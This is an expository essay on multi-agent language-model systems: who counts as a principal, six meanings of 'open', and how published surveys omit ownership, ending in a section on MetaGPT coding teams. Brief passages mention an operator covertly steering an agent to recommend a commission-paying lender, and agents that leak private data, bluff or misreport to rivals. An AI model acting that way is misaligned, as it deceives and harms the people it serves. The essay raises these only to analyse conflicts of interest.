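# Open and closed multi-agent systems, and the single-principal assumption in surveys of language-model agents

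## Agents, principals and the different meanings of "open"

A multi-agent system is a computer system in which two or more programs, called agents, each affect what the others know or do. The field is decades older than the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys earlier work on poker programs, simulated robot soccer and automated negotiation, where an agent does better if it can predict the others. More recently, developers have begun building multi-agent systems from language models. Several agents may divide up a programming job, or one person's shopping agent may deal with a shop's sales agent.

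Those two examples differ in who owns the agents. One developer usually owns every agent on the programming job and can overrule or stop any of them. Nobody has that power over both the shopper's agent and the shop's. Writers often call systems like the shopping one "open" and systems like the programming one "closed". But researchers also use "open" for at least five other properties, and a system can have most of them even when one party owns everything in it.

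### The parties behind an agent

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the available tools, observing the outcome, and starting again. A chatbot that returns one answer and stops is not an agent on this definition, because it never observes the outcome of its answer. Self-driving cars and chess engines also run in such loops, but language-model agents are general-purpose.

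Reid and colleagues also divide an agent into a model, a "harness" and a "scaffold". The model plans and reasons. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. The scaffold adds particular tools, services and memory. Different parties can supply these parts, so there can be more than one answer to whose agent it is.

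Suppose a baker pays a bookkeeping firm to chase unpaid invoices, and the firm has an agent write to the bakery's customers. The baker is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and to whom it answers. The bookkeeping firm is the operator, the party that runs the agent and can change or stop it. Here the firm runs the harness and decides which records and which email account the agent can reach. The AI company that trained the model is the model maker. One party often holds more than one of these roles. For example, a programmer who runs an agent on a laptop for personal use is both principal and operator. When different parties hold the roles, their interests can differ. The bookkeeping firm could tell the agent to recommend a lender that pays the firm commission, and the baker might never see that instruction.

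This use of "principal" follows *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different owners. Other papers define the term differently. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research, applies it to every participant in a system that others can address separately, so the agents themselves are the principals. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), the principal is the agent that splits a task into parts, hands them to sub-agents and combines the results. If a developer gives a job to one coordinating agent with four workers under it, the developer is the only principal under the first definition. Under the second, all five agents are principals, and the developer might not be one. Under the third, only the coordinating agent is a principal. The second definition suits tracing an attack from agent to agent,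 and the third suits studying what a delegating agent cannot see, but only the first keeps track of whom the agents work for.

Yang, Xu and colleagues decide whether a system has several agents by looking at interaction, regardless of the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model count as two if the output of each can affect the other through messages, shared files, joint decisions or delegated actions. A program that drafts, criticises and checks its own answer inside one participant counts as one agent, however many times it calls a model.

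*Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) tried to make a similar distinction exact, to exclude systems whose parts communicate so much that they are really a single agent. It takes the largest number of signals an agent can send to others and accept from them in each of its internal states, then adds these numbers over all states and all agents to get the system's interaction complexity. Global complexity is the number of transitions between states in a model of the whole system. A family of systems has a "multi-agent design" if each system has at least two agents and interaction complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of global complexity. Trains that share a single-track tunnel under one controller pass the test, because each extra train multiplies the possible joint states but adds only a few signals. The paper calls the measure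 preliminary, and it needs a finite list of possible signals. Language-model agents write to each other in free text, so the looser test of whether each can affect the other is the usable one here.

### One or many agents, one or many principals

A system can have one or several agents and one or several principals, which gives a grid of four combinations. Critch and Krueger use a version of this grid in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on catastrophic risk from AI. They describe "delegation" from people to AI systems and list the people first, so "single/multi" means one human party and several AI systems.

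| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| One principal | An agent that chases a bakery's unpaid invoices | A developer's coordinating agent with four workers under it |
| Several principals | An assistant that finds a meeting time for four colleagues | Three relatives' agents, one each, that plan a family trip |

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the easily overlooked case of one agent with several principals. It describes the agent's task as choosing the action *a* that maximizes *w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*), where each *U* measures how well the action serves one user and each *w* is the priority an outside rule gives that user. The agent must also follow rules about whose instructions override whose and who may see what. The tests use office scenarios. In one, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new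 model while an engineer tells it to continue and post updates to a personal blog. In another, the assistant must protect a salary database from people who falsely claim to have permission. In a third, it must arrange a meeting among people who gradually reveal their free hours.

The researchers tested 26 models and found that leading systems often failed to follow the order of priority when users conflicted, leaked more private information as conversations went on, and were slow to collect what they needed for a meeting. They attribute these failures to training, because the usual training data has a single "user" role and the usual method of learning from human feedback reduces preferences to one score. Some of the failure may come from the interface, since the models offered no separate roles for different users and the researchers had to put everybody's messages, labelled with names,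 into one. The priorities were also fixed in advance, so the results show how well models obey a stated ranking, not how a shared agent should weigh people whom nobody has ranked.

When several agents serve one principal, somebody can always settle a dispute. Qian and colleagues call a session single-principal if every agent in it is accountable to the same principal, directly or through a coordinating agent. It is multi-principal if at least two independent principals each have an agent and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In their family example, the relatives' agents disagree over whether to camp or stay in a boutique hotel, and whether to visit a theme park or a cultural workshop, and no agent or person has the authority to decide. The plan has to come from agreement, a rule the relatives accepted beforehand, or an arbiter they all recognise. Agents that serve one principal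 can largely take each other's good faith for granted, but agents of different principals may follow different safety rules and may gain from misreporting. Each principal therefore also needs a record of events that it can check without relying on the others.

The single-principal assumption is the often unstated premise that all the agents in a system answer to one principal. A system with one agent and several users already violates it, but the term "multi-principal system" is most useful for the bottom right cell, where the principals have their own agents. That cell also includes a mixed case. If the three relatives shared a single pool of agents, there would be several agents and several principals, but no agent would represent one relative against another.

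Counting principals is harder than counting agents. In the leading example in the MPAC proposal, Alice and Bob are engineers on one software team. Alice's agent fixes a security bug in two login files, while Bob's agent rewrites the same login code across three files. Neither engineer has authority over the other's agent, and Qian and colleagues treat the case as multi-principal. But Alice and Bob presumably have a manager who can tell both what to do. Critch and Krueger count an institution as one party when it is aligned and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as a single human, but they leave open when an institution meets that condition.

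A workable way to identify an agent's principal is to look at whom it acts for in the task at hand. Agents that edit a company's code act for the company, which is their single principal if someone there can settle conflicts between them. If two employees sent agents to haggle with each other over a second-hand bicycle, each agent would act for its own employee, so there would be two principals, even if the employer ran both agents on its own computers. The operator's power to switch an agent off does not make the operator its principal.

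Critch and Krueger also argued that a setting with one principal and one AI system tends to become one with many of both. Once one party can usefully delegate to one powerful AI system, outsiders will want to own or share control of it, and its creators may disagree over how to use it, both of which add principals. The creators also have reason to sell copies, and rival groups have reason to reproduce its capabilities, which adds systems. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. It is based on incentives around very capable AI, and it does not estimate when or how quickly these changes would happen. Their historical analogy for a setting with many principals and many systems is the "flash crash" in the stock market on 6 May 2010, which was caused by automated trading systems belonging to competing firms.

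### Six things "open" can mean

In research on multi-agent systems, the most established meaning of "open" is that a system's membership can change while it runs. Albrecht and Stone call a system closed if the number of agents stays constant throughout the interaction and all of them start at the same time. In an open system, agents may enter and leave at any moment, possibly without telling the others. Virtually all the work Albrecht and Stone surveyed assumed a closed system.

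This definition doesn't refer to owners. *Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hendrickx and Martin, 2017) analyses a system in which *n* agents each hold a number. At each step, a newcomer with a fresh random number replaces a randomly chosen agent with probability *p*; otherwise, two randomly chosen agents both replace their numbers with the average of the two. The agents would eventually agree if none were replaced, but replacements keep some disagreement in the group. If σ² is the variance among newcomers' numbers, the expected variance in the group settles at σ² × 2*p*(*n* − 1)/(*p* + 2*n* − 1), which is close to *p*σ² for a large group. With 25 agents and a replacement at one step in twenty on average, this is about 5% of the newcomers' variance. The formula is the same whether one firm owns all the agents or each has a different owner.

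Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023), in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, widened the idea of openness from agents to anything in the system that changes over time. They distinguish agent openness, task openness and type openness. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, call type openness "frame openness". Firefighting robots illustrate all three. A robot that runs out of water or breaks down leaves the group, which is agent openness. Fires ignite, spread and burn out, so the list of jobs changes, which is task openness. A robot that stays may change in its goals, preferences or abilities, which is type openness. Similarly, an operator who replaces a language-model agent's underlying model with a newer one changes the agent's abilities while the list of members stays the same.

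These changes cause technical problems because standard methods for training groups of agents by trial and error assume a fixed set of actions, and every new fire adds an action. In PLATO, each agent scores the fires burning at that moment and picks among them, so the set of actions can grow or shrink without retraining. The agents are all on one team with a common purpose, so openness in this example makes planning harder but gives no agent a reason to distrust another.

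A second research tradition uses "open" to mean that agents are independently owned. In *Extending Agents by Transmitting Protocols in Open Systems*, de Silva, Winikoff and Liu (2014) call a system open if its agents come from different organisations and may differ in their internal design. In their example, a buyer's agent finds an online laptop auction whose rules it does not know, so it asks the auctioneer's agent, which sends back a bidding procedure in machine-readable form. The buyer's agent inspects the procedure before bidding and rejects it if, for example, it would have to hand over a credit card number before making a bid. If the procedure calls for payment before delivery, however, inspection cannot show that the laptop will arrive. They propose that the buyer's agent ask for a guarantee just before it pays, which they call a partial solution. Their work was mostly theoretical,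 but the example shows that with independent ownership the buyer's agent has to consider whether the other side is honest, a question that does not arise among the firefighting robots.

Recent writing about language-model agents often uses this meaning. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026) contrasts early agents inside one application, whose owner controlled the model, instructions, tools and permissions, with a network where a user's agent may have to find a specialist agent that another organisation runs. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) draws a similar contrast, but its "closed ecosystems" combine central control with a common software framework. Either property can occur without the other, since one company can run agents on two frameworks and two companies can use the same one.

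"Open" can also describe a protocol. An open protocol is a published standard that anyone may implement, such as Agent2Agent, a set of rules for how agents exchange messages and hand over tasks. De Silva and colleagues treated this separately from ownership. They noted that agents from different organisations may use incompatible communication standards, then assumed a common one so they could focus on safety. A shared standard lets agents with different owners understand each other, but it doesn't require anyone to admit those agents to a system.

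In news about AI, "open" most often means that people can download something. For open-source software this is the code, and for an "open-weight" model it is the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model behave as it does. The 26 models in the study by Yang, Zhu and colleagues included both open-weight and proprietary ones. Anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model without the maker's permission, so downloadable weights affect who can be an operator, but not which agents may join a given system.

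*Work Agents* (2026) uses "work openness" for a scale that runs from jobs where the request already specifies the relevant objects, rules and people to jobs where the agent has to discover them along the way. For example, when a customer asks a bank's agent to unlock a card, the agent has to look up the policy and check the card's status before it learns that the card is under a security hold and must not be unlocked, and that it should offer to pass the case to the security team. Work openness differs from the task openness of Eck and colleagues, in which jobs come and go, because the bank's agent has one job throughout but does not yet know its surroundings.

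The remaining meaning of "open" comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. There, an open system is traditionally a process whose next step depends on inputs from its environment that it does not control. A ticket machine is open in this sense because passengers press the buttons, and so is every language-model agent with a tool. Jamroga and colleagues found this meaning "rather disappointing" for multi-agent work and wanted a definition based on agents joining and leaving freely.

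### Openness as a degree

Jamroga and colleagues therefore treated openness as a quantity. Their measure is the smallest number of changes needed to make a formal model of a system work as it should after one agent has been added and nothing else altered. This is the degree of openness with respect to adding that agent, and a similar count applies to removing one. A perfectly open system needs no changes. The degree depends on which agent is added. Adding another train to the shared tunnel is easy, whereas adding a second controller may not be.

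Their worked example is the dining cryptographers puzzle. A group of cryptographers finishes dinner and learns that either one of them or their employer has paid the bill. They want to know which, without finding out who among them paid. Each pair of neighbours secretly tosses a coin. Everybody then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, and a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid, and an even number means that the employer did.

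The paper models three versions. In the first, no public announcement is possible, and each cryptographer sends the result to every other one over a private channel. A new guest needs a channel to each of the *n* people already there, so adding one takes 10*n* + 54 changes. In the standard version, everybody announces aloud, so adding a guest takes 54 changes regardless of the size of the party. In the last version, the cryptographers have no assigned seats or names and find their own neighbours before the protocol starts, so adding a guest requires no changes.

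| Version of the protocol | Changes to add one cryptographer | With 10 already present | With 100 already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels between all pairs | 10*n* + 54 | 154 | 1,054 |
| Public announcements, assigned seats | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Public announcements, guests find their own neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper treats the gap between 54 and zero as bigger than it looks. Any number above zero means that somebody has to work out a correct procedure for admitting newcomers and carry it out each time, while at zero newcomers can join without one. That distinction carries over well to language-model agents, even though the exact counts come from small formal models and the paper leaves a fuller study of the measure for later. The count doesn't cover who is allowed to add agents. A company can build an internal system that accepts a new agent with no changes and still let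 nobody outside the company add one.

### Which meaning to use

The meanings come apart in both directions, as four invented but ordinary systems show.

| System | Agents come and go | Independent owners | Public protocol | Downloadable weights | Outsiders may enter under a general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's fixed team of agents on open-weight models, linked by Agent2Agent | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
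| A coding system whose lead agent creates and dismisses workers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| One firm's buying agent and a supplier's sales agent, joined by private contract | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A marketplace that takes any registered seller's agent through its own private interface | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The bank's system could use open models and an open protocol, and one party would still own every agent and decide which ones take part. The marketplace uses neither, yet a stranger's agent can join it.

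From here on, an open system is one that independent parties' own agents can enter under a general rule. In a closed system, one party or a fixed group decides which agents take part. A general rule sets conditions for entry without naming the parties, so nobody has to decide case by case whether to admit a newcomer. The conditions may be strict, such as identity checks, a deposit or a test. The terms "changing membership", "open protocol" and "open weights" cover the other meanings of "open".

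The choice follows from the problem of ownership. A system with a single principal can have changing membership, public protocols, downloadable weights and undefined tasks, so none of these tests the single-principal assumption. Independent ownership does, but used alone it would group the buyer and supplier in the table with the marketplace. Those two firms chose each other, can check each other's record beforehand and sue afterwards, and have a contract that limits how many agents each side may use. Much of this no longer holds when the entry rule admits strangers.

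Yang, Xu and colleagues point out a related problem with security claims. Researchers often state that a group of agents can tolerate a given share of malicious members, but in open systems, and in systems where agents create other agents, the population can change during a run, and the malicious share with it. The claim is therefore incomplete until researchers specify who can join and what counts as one participant, because a person who can register a thousand agents can be a majority. Yang, Xu and colleagues also describe membership with two separate pairs of terms, "closed or open" for who may join and "static or dynamic" for whether the membership changes during a run.

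Open and multi-principal are therefore different properties. The buyer and the supplier form a closed system with two principals. An open system with one principal is rarer, because an outsider who brings an agent usually has a purpose of their own. It could arise where outside agents only carry out others' instructions, as when a shopper's agent hires a stranger's specialist agent for a single job. The shopper is then nominally the principal, and the stranger is only the operator. As with the baker and the bookkeeping firm, whether the hired agent acts only for the shopper depends on what else its operator has told it to do.

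## What published surveys of language-model multi-agent systems sort by

Newcomers to a field often start with a survey paper, and the categories it sorts research into affect which systems they think of as similar. If a survey sorts only by how messages travel between agents, a company's team of coding agents and a marketplace of strangers' agents can end up in the same category.

The eight surveys compared here date from October 2023 to August 2026. Seven have no category for who owns the agents. How much this matters depends partly on why they omit it, and some of the reasons are good.

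### The categories in eight surveys

*Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes each system under four headings. Interface is how the agents perceive and affect their surroundings, profiling is how each agent gets its role and traits, communication is how the agents exchange messages, and capability acquisition is how they improve through feedback and memory. Under communication, the survey also distinguishes agents that cooperate, debate or compete.

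Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, sort collaboration channels, the links through which agents work together. They describe each channel by which agents take part, whether it is cooperative, competitive or mixed, its structure (such as peer-to-peer or centralised), and its strategy (such as fixed rules or assigned roles). They also record how a system coordinates several channels.

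Other surveys choose a single organising idea. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) sorts systems by how much the agents organise themselves and how closely the system follows its users' intentions. Each of the two has three levels, which makes nine combinations, and the survey applies these to 12 aspects of a system's design, for 108 options in all. *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts 125 papers by purpose: solving a task, simulating something such as a town, or evaluating the agents themselves. *Beyond Self-Talk* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts by communication, including who can talk to whom, why they talk and in what order.

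Two surveys sort multi-agent systems mainly by the shape of the network. *Large Language Model Agent* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes central control, decentralised collaboration and hybrids of the two. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) distinguishes chains, in which each agent hands its work to the next; stars, which have a coordinator in the middle; and meshes, in which agents interact more freely.

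Only *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from who owns the agents. It covers networks of agents that belong to different parties and have no common system for checking identities, granting permissions, keeping records or making payments. It sorts the resulting problems by what a participant needs to be able to trust, such as another agent's identity or its authority to act.

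| Survey | Sorts mainly by | Does the definition presuppose a shared goal? | Is ownership a category? | Can outside agents join? | Who sets the sides when agents compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Händler, 2023 | Autonomy and alignment | Yes, one that a user enters | No | Not a category | Competition is not a category |
| Guo and colleagues, 2024 | Interface, profiling, communication, capabilities | Partly | No | Not a category; the system may create agents | Researchers, in games and simulations |
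| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Purpose | Partly | No | Not a category | Competition is not a category; examples include games |
| Tran and colleagues, 2025 | Properties of collaboration channels | Yes | No | Not a category; the number of agents may change | Designers, mostly through prompts |
| Yan and colleagues, 2025 | Communication | No | No | Discussed under protocols, but not used for sorting | Mostly researchers, in games and simulations |
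| Luo and colleagues, 2025 | Who controls the collaboration | Partly | No | Not a category | Researchers, in debates and safety tests |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, 2026 | Shape of the network and roles | Yes | No | Not a category | Designers, in debates and simulated markets |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Kinds of trust | No | It defines the subject | Yes | Independent owners |

Three surveys partly assume that the agents in a system share a goal, each in a different way. Guo and colleagues ask how systems match "the collective objectives they are designed to achieve", but also allow for competing agents with goals of their own. Chen and colleagues define a system as agents able to interact and collaborate in a shared environment, which does not require them to share a goal. Luo and colleagues treat multi-agent work as collaboration throughout, but give no formal definition that excludes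 rivals.

A system can change its membership without being open to outside agents. Guo and colleagues describe some systems that create new agents while running, to meet a need that has come up. Tran and colleagues let the number of agents change with "the current requirements of the system". In both cases the system's needs determine which agents take part, with no provision for an outsider who wants to add an agent for their own reasons.

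Even Zhu and colleagues use ownership more to define their subject than to sort the systems within it. Their five kinds of trust would not distinguish a network with two owners from one with two thousand. They do ask whether a participant can verify who owns an agent, which matters little when one developer owns all the agents.

### A shared goal written as a formula

Tran and colleagues give the clearest statement of a common goal, because they write it in symbols. Each agent *a* has a model *m*, an objective *o*, an environment *e*, an input *x* and an output *y*. A system *S* has a set of agents *A*, a shared environment *E*, a set of channels *C*, and a collective set of goals called *O*<sub>collab</sub>. The system turns an input into an output:

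*y*<sub>collab</sub> = *S*(*O*<sub>collab</sub>, *E*, *x*<sub>collab</sub> | *A*, *C*)

Tran and colleagues say that collective goals may be split into separate objectives for the agents, in a way that keeps each agent in line with the overall goal. This describes a developer's team of agents well, since the developer wants a working program and has one agent write code and another test it. It poorly describes a shopper's agent haggling with a shop's agent, because nobody divided an overall goal between them. The shopper wanted a low price and the shop wanted a high one before either agent was involved.

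Competition has a place in the formula too. For cooperation, Tran and colleagues set *O*<sub>collab</sub> equal to the union of all the agents' objectives. For competition, they write

*O*<sub>collab</sub> = {*o*<sub>i</sub> | *o*<sub>i</sub> ≠ *o*<sub>j</sub>, ∀ *i* ≠ *j*}

which means a set of objectives no two of which are the same. Read literally, this condition is too weak. The coder and the tester have different objectives, so they would count as competitors. A condition for real rivalry would have to express that one agent's success comes at another's expense, which Tran and colleagues do convey in words when they describe goals that clash. But neither the words nor the symbols record who chose the objectives. Two agents whose opposing instructions came from one researcher look the same in this notation as two agents that work for opposing parties.

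The definition also assumes that the agents have "a common ground", for example that they all use English and stay on topic. A developer who writes every agent's instructions can reasonably expect this. Someone dealing with a stranger's agent may be able to count on it to use English, but has to find out whether it will stay on topic.

### A staged debate and a conflict between owners

Debate is the most common way to set language-model agents against each other. In a 2023 method by Du and colleagues, several agents each answer a question, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until they agree. The aim is to catch mistakes a single agent would miss.

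The surveys differ on whether debate between agents counts as competition. Guo and colleagues give debate its own category. Yan and colleagues put it under cooperation, as "cooperation through debate". Luo and colleagues list it twice, as decentralised collaboration and as a form of competitive learning. All three classifications are defensible, since the agents compete by arguing against each other but do so to produce an answer that one person wants.

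When two owners are in conflict, their purposes differ as well. Tran and colleagues describe a debate in which two agents argue opposite sides and a third judges. The designer doesn't mind which side wins, as long as the judge's answer is right. The designer can also read both sides' instructions, rewrite them if the arguments are poor, and stop the debate at any time. The judge's decision is final because the designer built the system that way.

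Suppose two companies' agents argue over whether a shipment arrived damaged. The company whose agent loses the argument will lose money. Neither company can read the other's instructions, and neither has reason to accept a judge the other built. If the seller's agent argues badly, the buyer has no interest in improving it.

Competition counts as assigned if one person could swap the two sides' instructions without anyone losing out, and as owner-based otherwise. The designer of a debate handed out the sides, so they can swap them freely, and might do so to check that the judge isn't biased towards whoever speaks first. The two companies would never agree to a swap, so their competition is owner-based.

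In most of the surveys' examples of competition, researchers assigned the agents to compete. Tran and colleagues mention two agents that play tic-tac-toe because their prompts tell them to, and a simulated town in which two agents run rival restaurants and compete for 50 customers. The restaurant study looks closest to a real market, but the researchers gave each manager a daily report on the other restaurant's menu, customer numbers and feedback. Real restaurant owners can read a rival's menu, but they would usually have to guess at much of the rest.

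None of Guo and colleagues' 11 entries on problem solving, which include software development and robotics, involves competition. Competition appears in six of their 20 entries on simulation: two party games with hidden roles, a board game about diplomacy, an information market, a town with restaurants and a war. In all six, the system's designers wrote at least some of the agents' profiles. Of the 68 systems that Yan and colleagues classified by goal, 49 were cooperative, 15 mixed and four competitive. One of the four is a team of agents that debates against humans, so its opponents come from outside the system but aren't agents.

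The category that mixes cooperation and competition is even broader. Tran and colleagues include both simulated negotiations in which agents value things differently and trade concessions, and "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a selection mechanism picks specialised parts of a single neural network for each input. Those parts belong to one model, so the category can't be defined by the presence of separate parties.

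Arunkumar and colleagues list how each of nine systems resolves conflicts. The methods include a reviewer that rejects bad work, a "verifier" agent, a human who steps in, and a controller that chooses which agent acts. These settle disagreements within a team about its work, and they depend on someone having the authority to decide. The list also includes a simulated financial market, which uses "market equilibrium". That method could in principle work between agents with separate owners, but one designer creates all the traders in the simulation.

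Researchers can still learn something about competition between agents with different owners by studying competition that a designer assigns. An agent instructed to win may bluff or hide information whether or not it has a real owner, and simulations can test this safely and at little expense. They are less informative about conditions the designer sets, such as what each side knows, who may enter, and what happens to a side that breaks an agreement.

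### How far "most surveys" holds up

The claim that most surveys assume a single owner has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version is that they don't sort systems by ownership, which is true of seven of the eight. The stronger version, which doesn't follow from the weaker one, is that they take for granted that one party owns every agent. Händler, Tran and colleagues, and Arunkumar and colleagues come closest to assuming this, because they describe agents that pursue a common goal or complete a common workflow. The examples and the emphasis on collaboration in the surveys by Guo, Chen and Luo and their colleagues suggest the same assumption. Yan and colleagues don't fit the stronger version, since they define a system by its communication and allow for competing goals.

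The sample can't show what most surveys do, because it is small and hand-picked. It includes the surveys by Guo and colleagues and by Tran and colleagues because both offer general frameworks for the field. The next five add variety in date and approach, and the survey by Zhu and colleagues is there as a known exception. Even if the eight were a random draw, seven out of eight would give a 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 47% to over 99%.

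Zhu and colleagues cite separate surveys of agent protocols and of the "Internet of Agents", a name for networks in which agents from different organisations find and use each other. A search for surveys of "multi-agent systems" will tend to miss these. Including them would probably lower the share of surveys that ignore ownership, so the pattern may not hold beyond general surveys of multi-agent systems.

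The surveys' timing also makes it reasonable that they left out ownership. Five of the eight came out before Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025, the latest of them by less than two weeks. Nearly all the systems published by then had one developer, so a column for ownership would have distinguished few of them. The old categories become a problem when people use them for newer systems that do differ in ownership.

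The three later surveys took different approaches. Yan and colleagues first posted theirs in February 2025, but a revised version describes Agent2Agent and the Agent Network Protocol, which they expect to support collaboration across organisations. They still left protocols out of their main classification, on the grounds that researchers had not yet studied or used them widely. Arunkumar and colleagues, writing in January 2026, still sorted multi-agent systems by network shape and roles. Zhu and colleagues put independent ownership at the centre. Three surveys are too few to show a trend, but the omission was no longer universal.

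Zhu and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier surveys, which they call "architecture- or capability-oriented". They have a stake in this complaint because they want to show a gap that a blockchain, a record that many parties keep jointly, could fill. The gap is real, but a blockchain isn't necessarily needed to fill it. A marketplace operator can also check identities, hold payments and keep records, provided that both sides trust the operator. Zhu and colleagues accept that a blockchain could not verify whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information true.

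### Benevolent agents

Researchers questioned the assumption of a common goal decades before language-model agents existed. In the early 1980s, much of the field, then called distributed artificial intelligence, dealt with programs that worked on parts of the same problem. In *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), Rosenschein and Genesereth instead studied agents with "disparate goals". According to a Hebrew University page on this early research, they coined the term "benevolent agents" for the parts of earlier systems, which were assumed to share a common interest. The benevolent-agent assumption is that agents have the same goals, or at least goals that don't conflict. Some later writers used "benevolent" differently, for an agent that agrees to every request for help.

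Rosenschein and Genesereth added communication and promises to an earlier model in which agents could not talk to each other. They showed that agents could then make deals to settle conflicts, and that without communication agents could not coordinate some mutually beneficial actions.

An invented example shows why ownership matters. Two delivery robots share a loading bay full of empty crates. If both clear crates, each delivery earns $3 more. If only one does, its delivery gains nothing because of the lost time, while the other gains $5. If neither does, each gains $1.

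If one company owns both robots, it tells both to clear the crates, because that earns $6 in total, compared with $5 if only one robot clears and $2 if neither does. If the robots have different owners, each owner does better by leaving the crates alone, earning $5 instead of $3 if the other robot clears and $1 instead of nothing if it doesn't. Both robots therefore leave the crates and earn $1 each, although both could have earned $3. An agreement to clear together solves the problem only if it is binding, because otherwise each owner would gain by breaking it.

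The benevolent-agent assumption is about the agents' goals, while the single-principal assumption is about whom they answer to. The two often hold together, but either can hold without the other. The debating agents have opposing goals but answer to one principal. Firefighting robots from two neighbouring towns may share a goal but answer to different principals.

Later work in this tradition gave each agent its own measure of success but had none for the system as a whole, which is nearly the opposite of Tran and colleagues' collective set of goals. In 1994 Durfee and Rosenschein also distinguished distributed problem solving from multi-agent systems. By their distinction, a developer's coding team is closer to distributed problem solving, while the shopper's and shop's agents are clearly a multi-agent system. Surveys of language-model agents now use "multi-agent system" for both.

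The same year, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, explained why the difference would matter to ordinary people. They expected software agents to run on home computers and help their owners handle information. They pointed out that such an agent would have to deal with "the agents of other people", for example to arrange a meeting, and with companies' agents to get its owner something from a company's database.

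### The name without the theory

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) argues that much of the research on language-model agents adopted the term "multi-agent system" but ignored the theory behind it. Co-author Michael Wooldridge worked on agents long before language models. The paper warns that researchers could waste years on problems that older research on multi-agent systems has already dealt with.

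Part of La Malfa and colleagues' criticism concerns social ability, which in the older theory means that an intelligent agent can work out what other agents want, negotiate with them and win their cooperation when it needs it. They say that developers mostly script the roles of language-model agents through prompts, and that a coordinator or a fixed workflow makes the agents cooperate. The underlying models have learned to answer a user's requests and have had little training in dealing with each other. Yang, Zhu and colleagues gave a similar explanation for models' trouble with several users. La Malfa and colleagues also cite a study of closed teams by Cemri and colleagues, in which 37% of the failures came from misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

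La Malfa and colleagues support their argument with counts of published papers. The largest covers about 110 papers from 2023 to 2025 and concerns the environments in which the agents operate. For each paper that gave enough detail, they recorded five properties, including how much of the environment an agent can see and whether the environment is deterministic, meaning that the same action always has the same effect. Most environments were partially observable, so each agent saw only part of the situation. Most were also deterministic, and the great majority used text. The count is evidence that researchers test agents in a narrow range of settings, but it can't show how common the single-principal assumption is, because they did not record who owned the agents or whether the agents shared a goal.

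La Malfa and colleagues found 22 papers on asynchronous agents, which act in their own time without waiting for a common schedule. For comparison, they mention a list of more than 1,400 articles on multi-agent systems built from language models. The small number bears on ownership because a developer with a single team can make the agents take turns, while two companies have no common scheduler, so each one's agent may receive a new offer before it has finished considering the last. Asynchronous agents can also belong to one owner, but a field that rarely studies them is poorly prepared for dealings between companies' agents.

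La Malfa and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that coordinators and simple workflows are enough. This objection is strong for closed teams. If one person owns every agent and wants one result, the agents have little need to negotiate, and the owner hardly cares whether the system counts as multi-agent. The objection is much weaker when agents have different owners, because no coordinator has authority over all of them.

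Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, approach language-model agents from the older tradition and take up this criticism. They suggest that many current systems might be better described as distributed applications of language models, but their classification has no category for ownership either. They sort by who controls the workflow, by how the agents collaborate, which includes negotiation and bidding, and by whether the agents are alike, meaning that they run on the same language model. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent that both run on GPT-4 would therefore count as a homogeneous system, while a single developer's team that mixes two models would not.

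## Coding teams run by one operator

A team of agents that writes software for one user is the kind of system the general surveys describe best. Such teams also show most clearly which problems disappear when one party owns every agent and which remain.

### MetaGPT's simulated software company

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) organises language-model agents as a small software company with five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality tester. Each role has a profile with a name, a goal and constraints. Some roles also have their own tools, such as web search for the product manager and code execution for the engineer.

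The agents work in a fixed order. The product manager turns the user's request into a requirements document. The architect turns that into a technical design, the project manager splits the design into tasks, the engineer writes the code, and the tester writes tests for it. Agents hand over documents and diagrams in a set format because Hong and colleagues expected information to get distorted as agents passed it along in free conversation. The agents put all the documents into a shared message pool. Each agent subscribes to the kinds of message its role needs and starts work once it has everything it depends on.

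The engineer also runs its own code and tries up to three times to fix any errors. On a set of small software projects, this step cut the average number of corrections a person had to make from 2.25 to 0.83. Adding roles also seemed to help, in a comparison that used only two tasks. With an engineer alone, the programs scored 1 out of 4 for whether they ran properly and needed ten corrections. With all the roles except the tester, they scored 4 and needed 2.5 corrections, while the cost rose from about $0.92 to $1.39.

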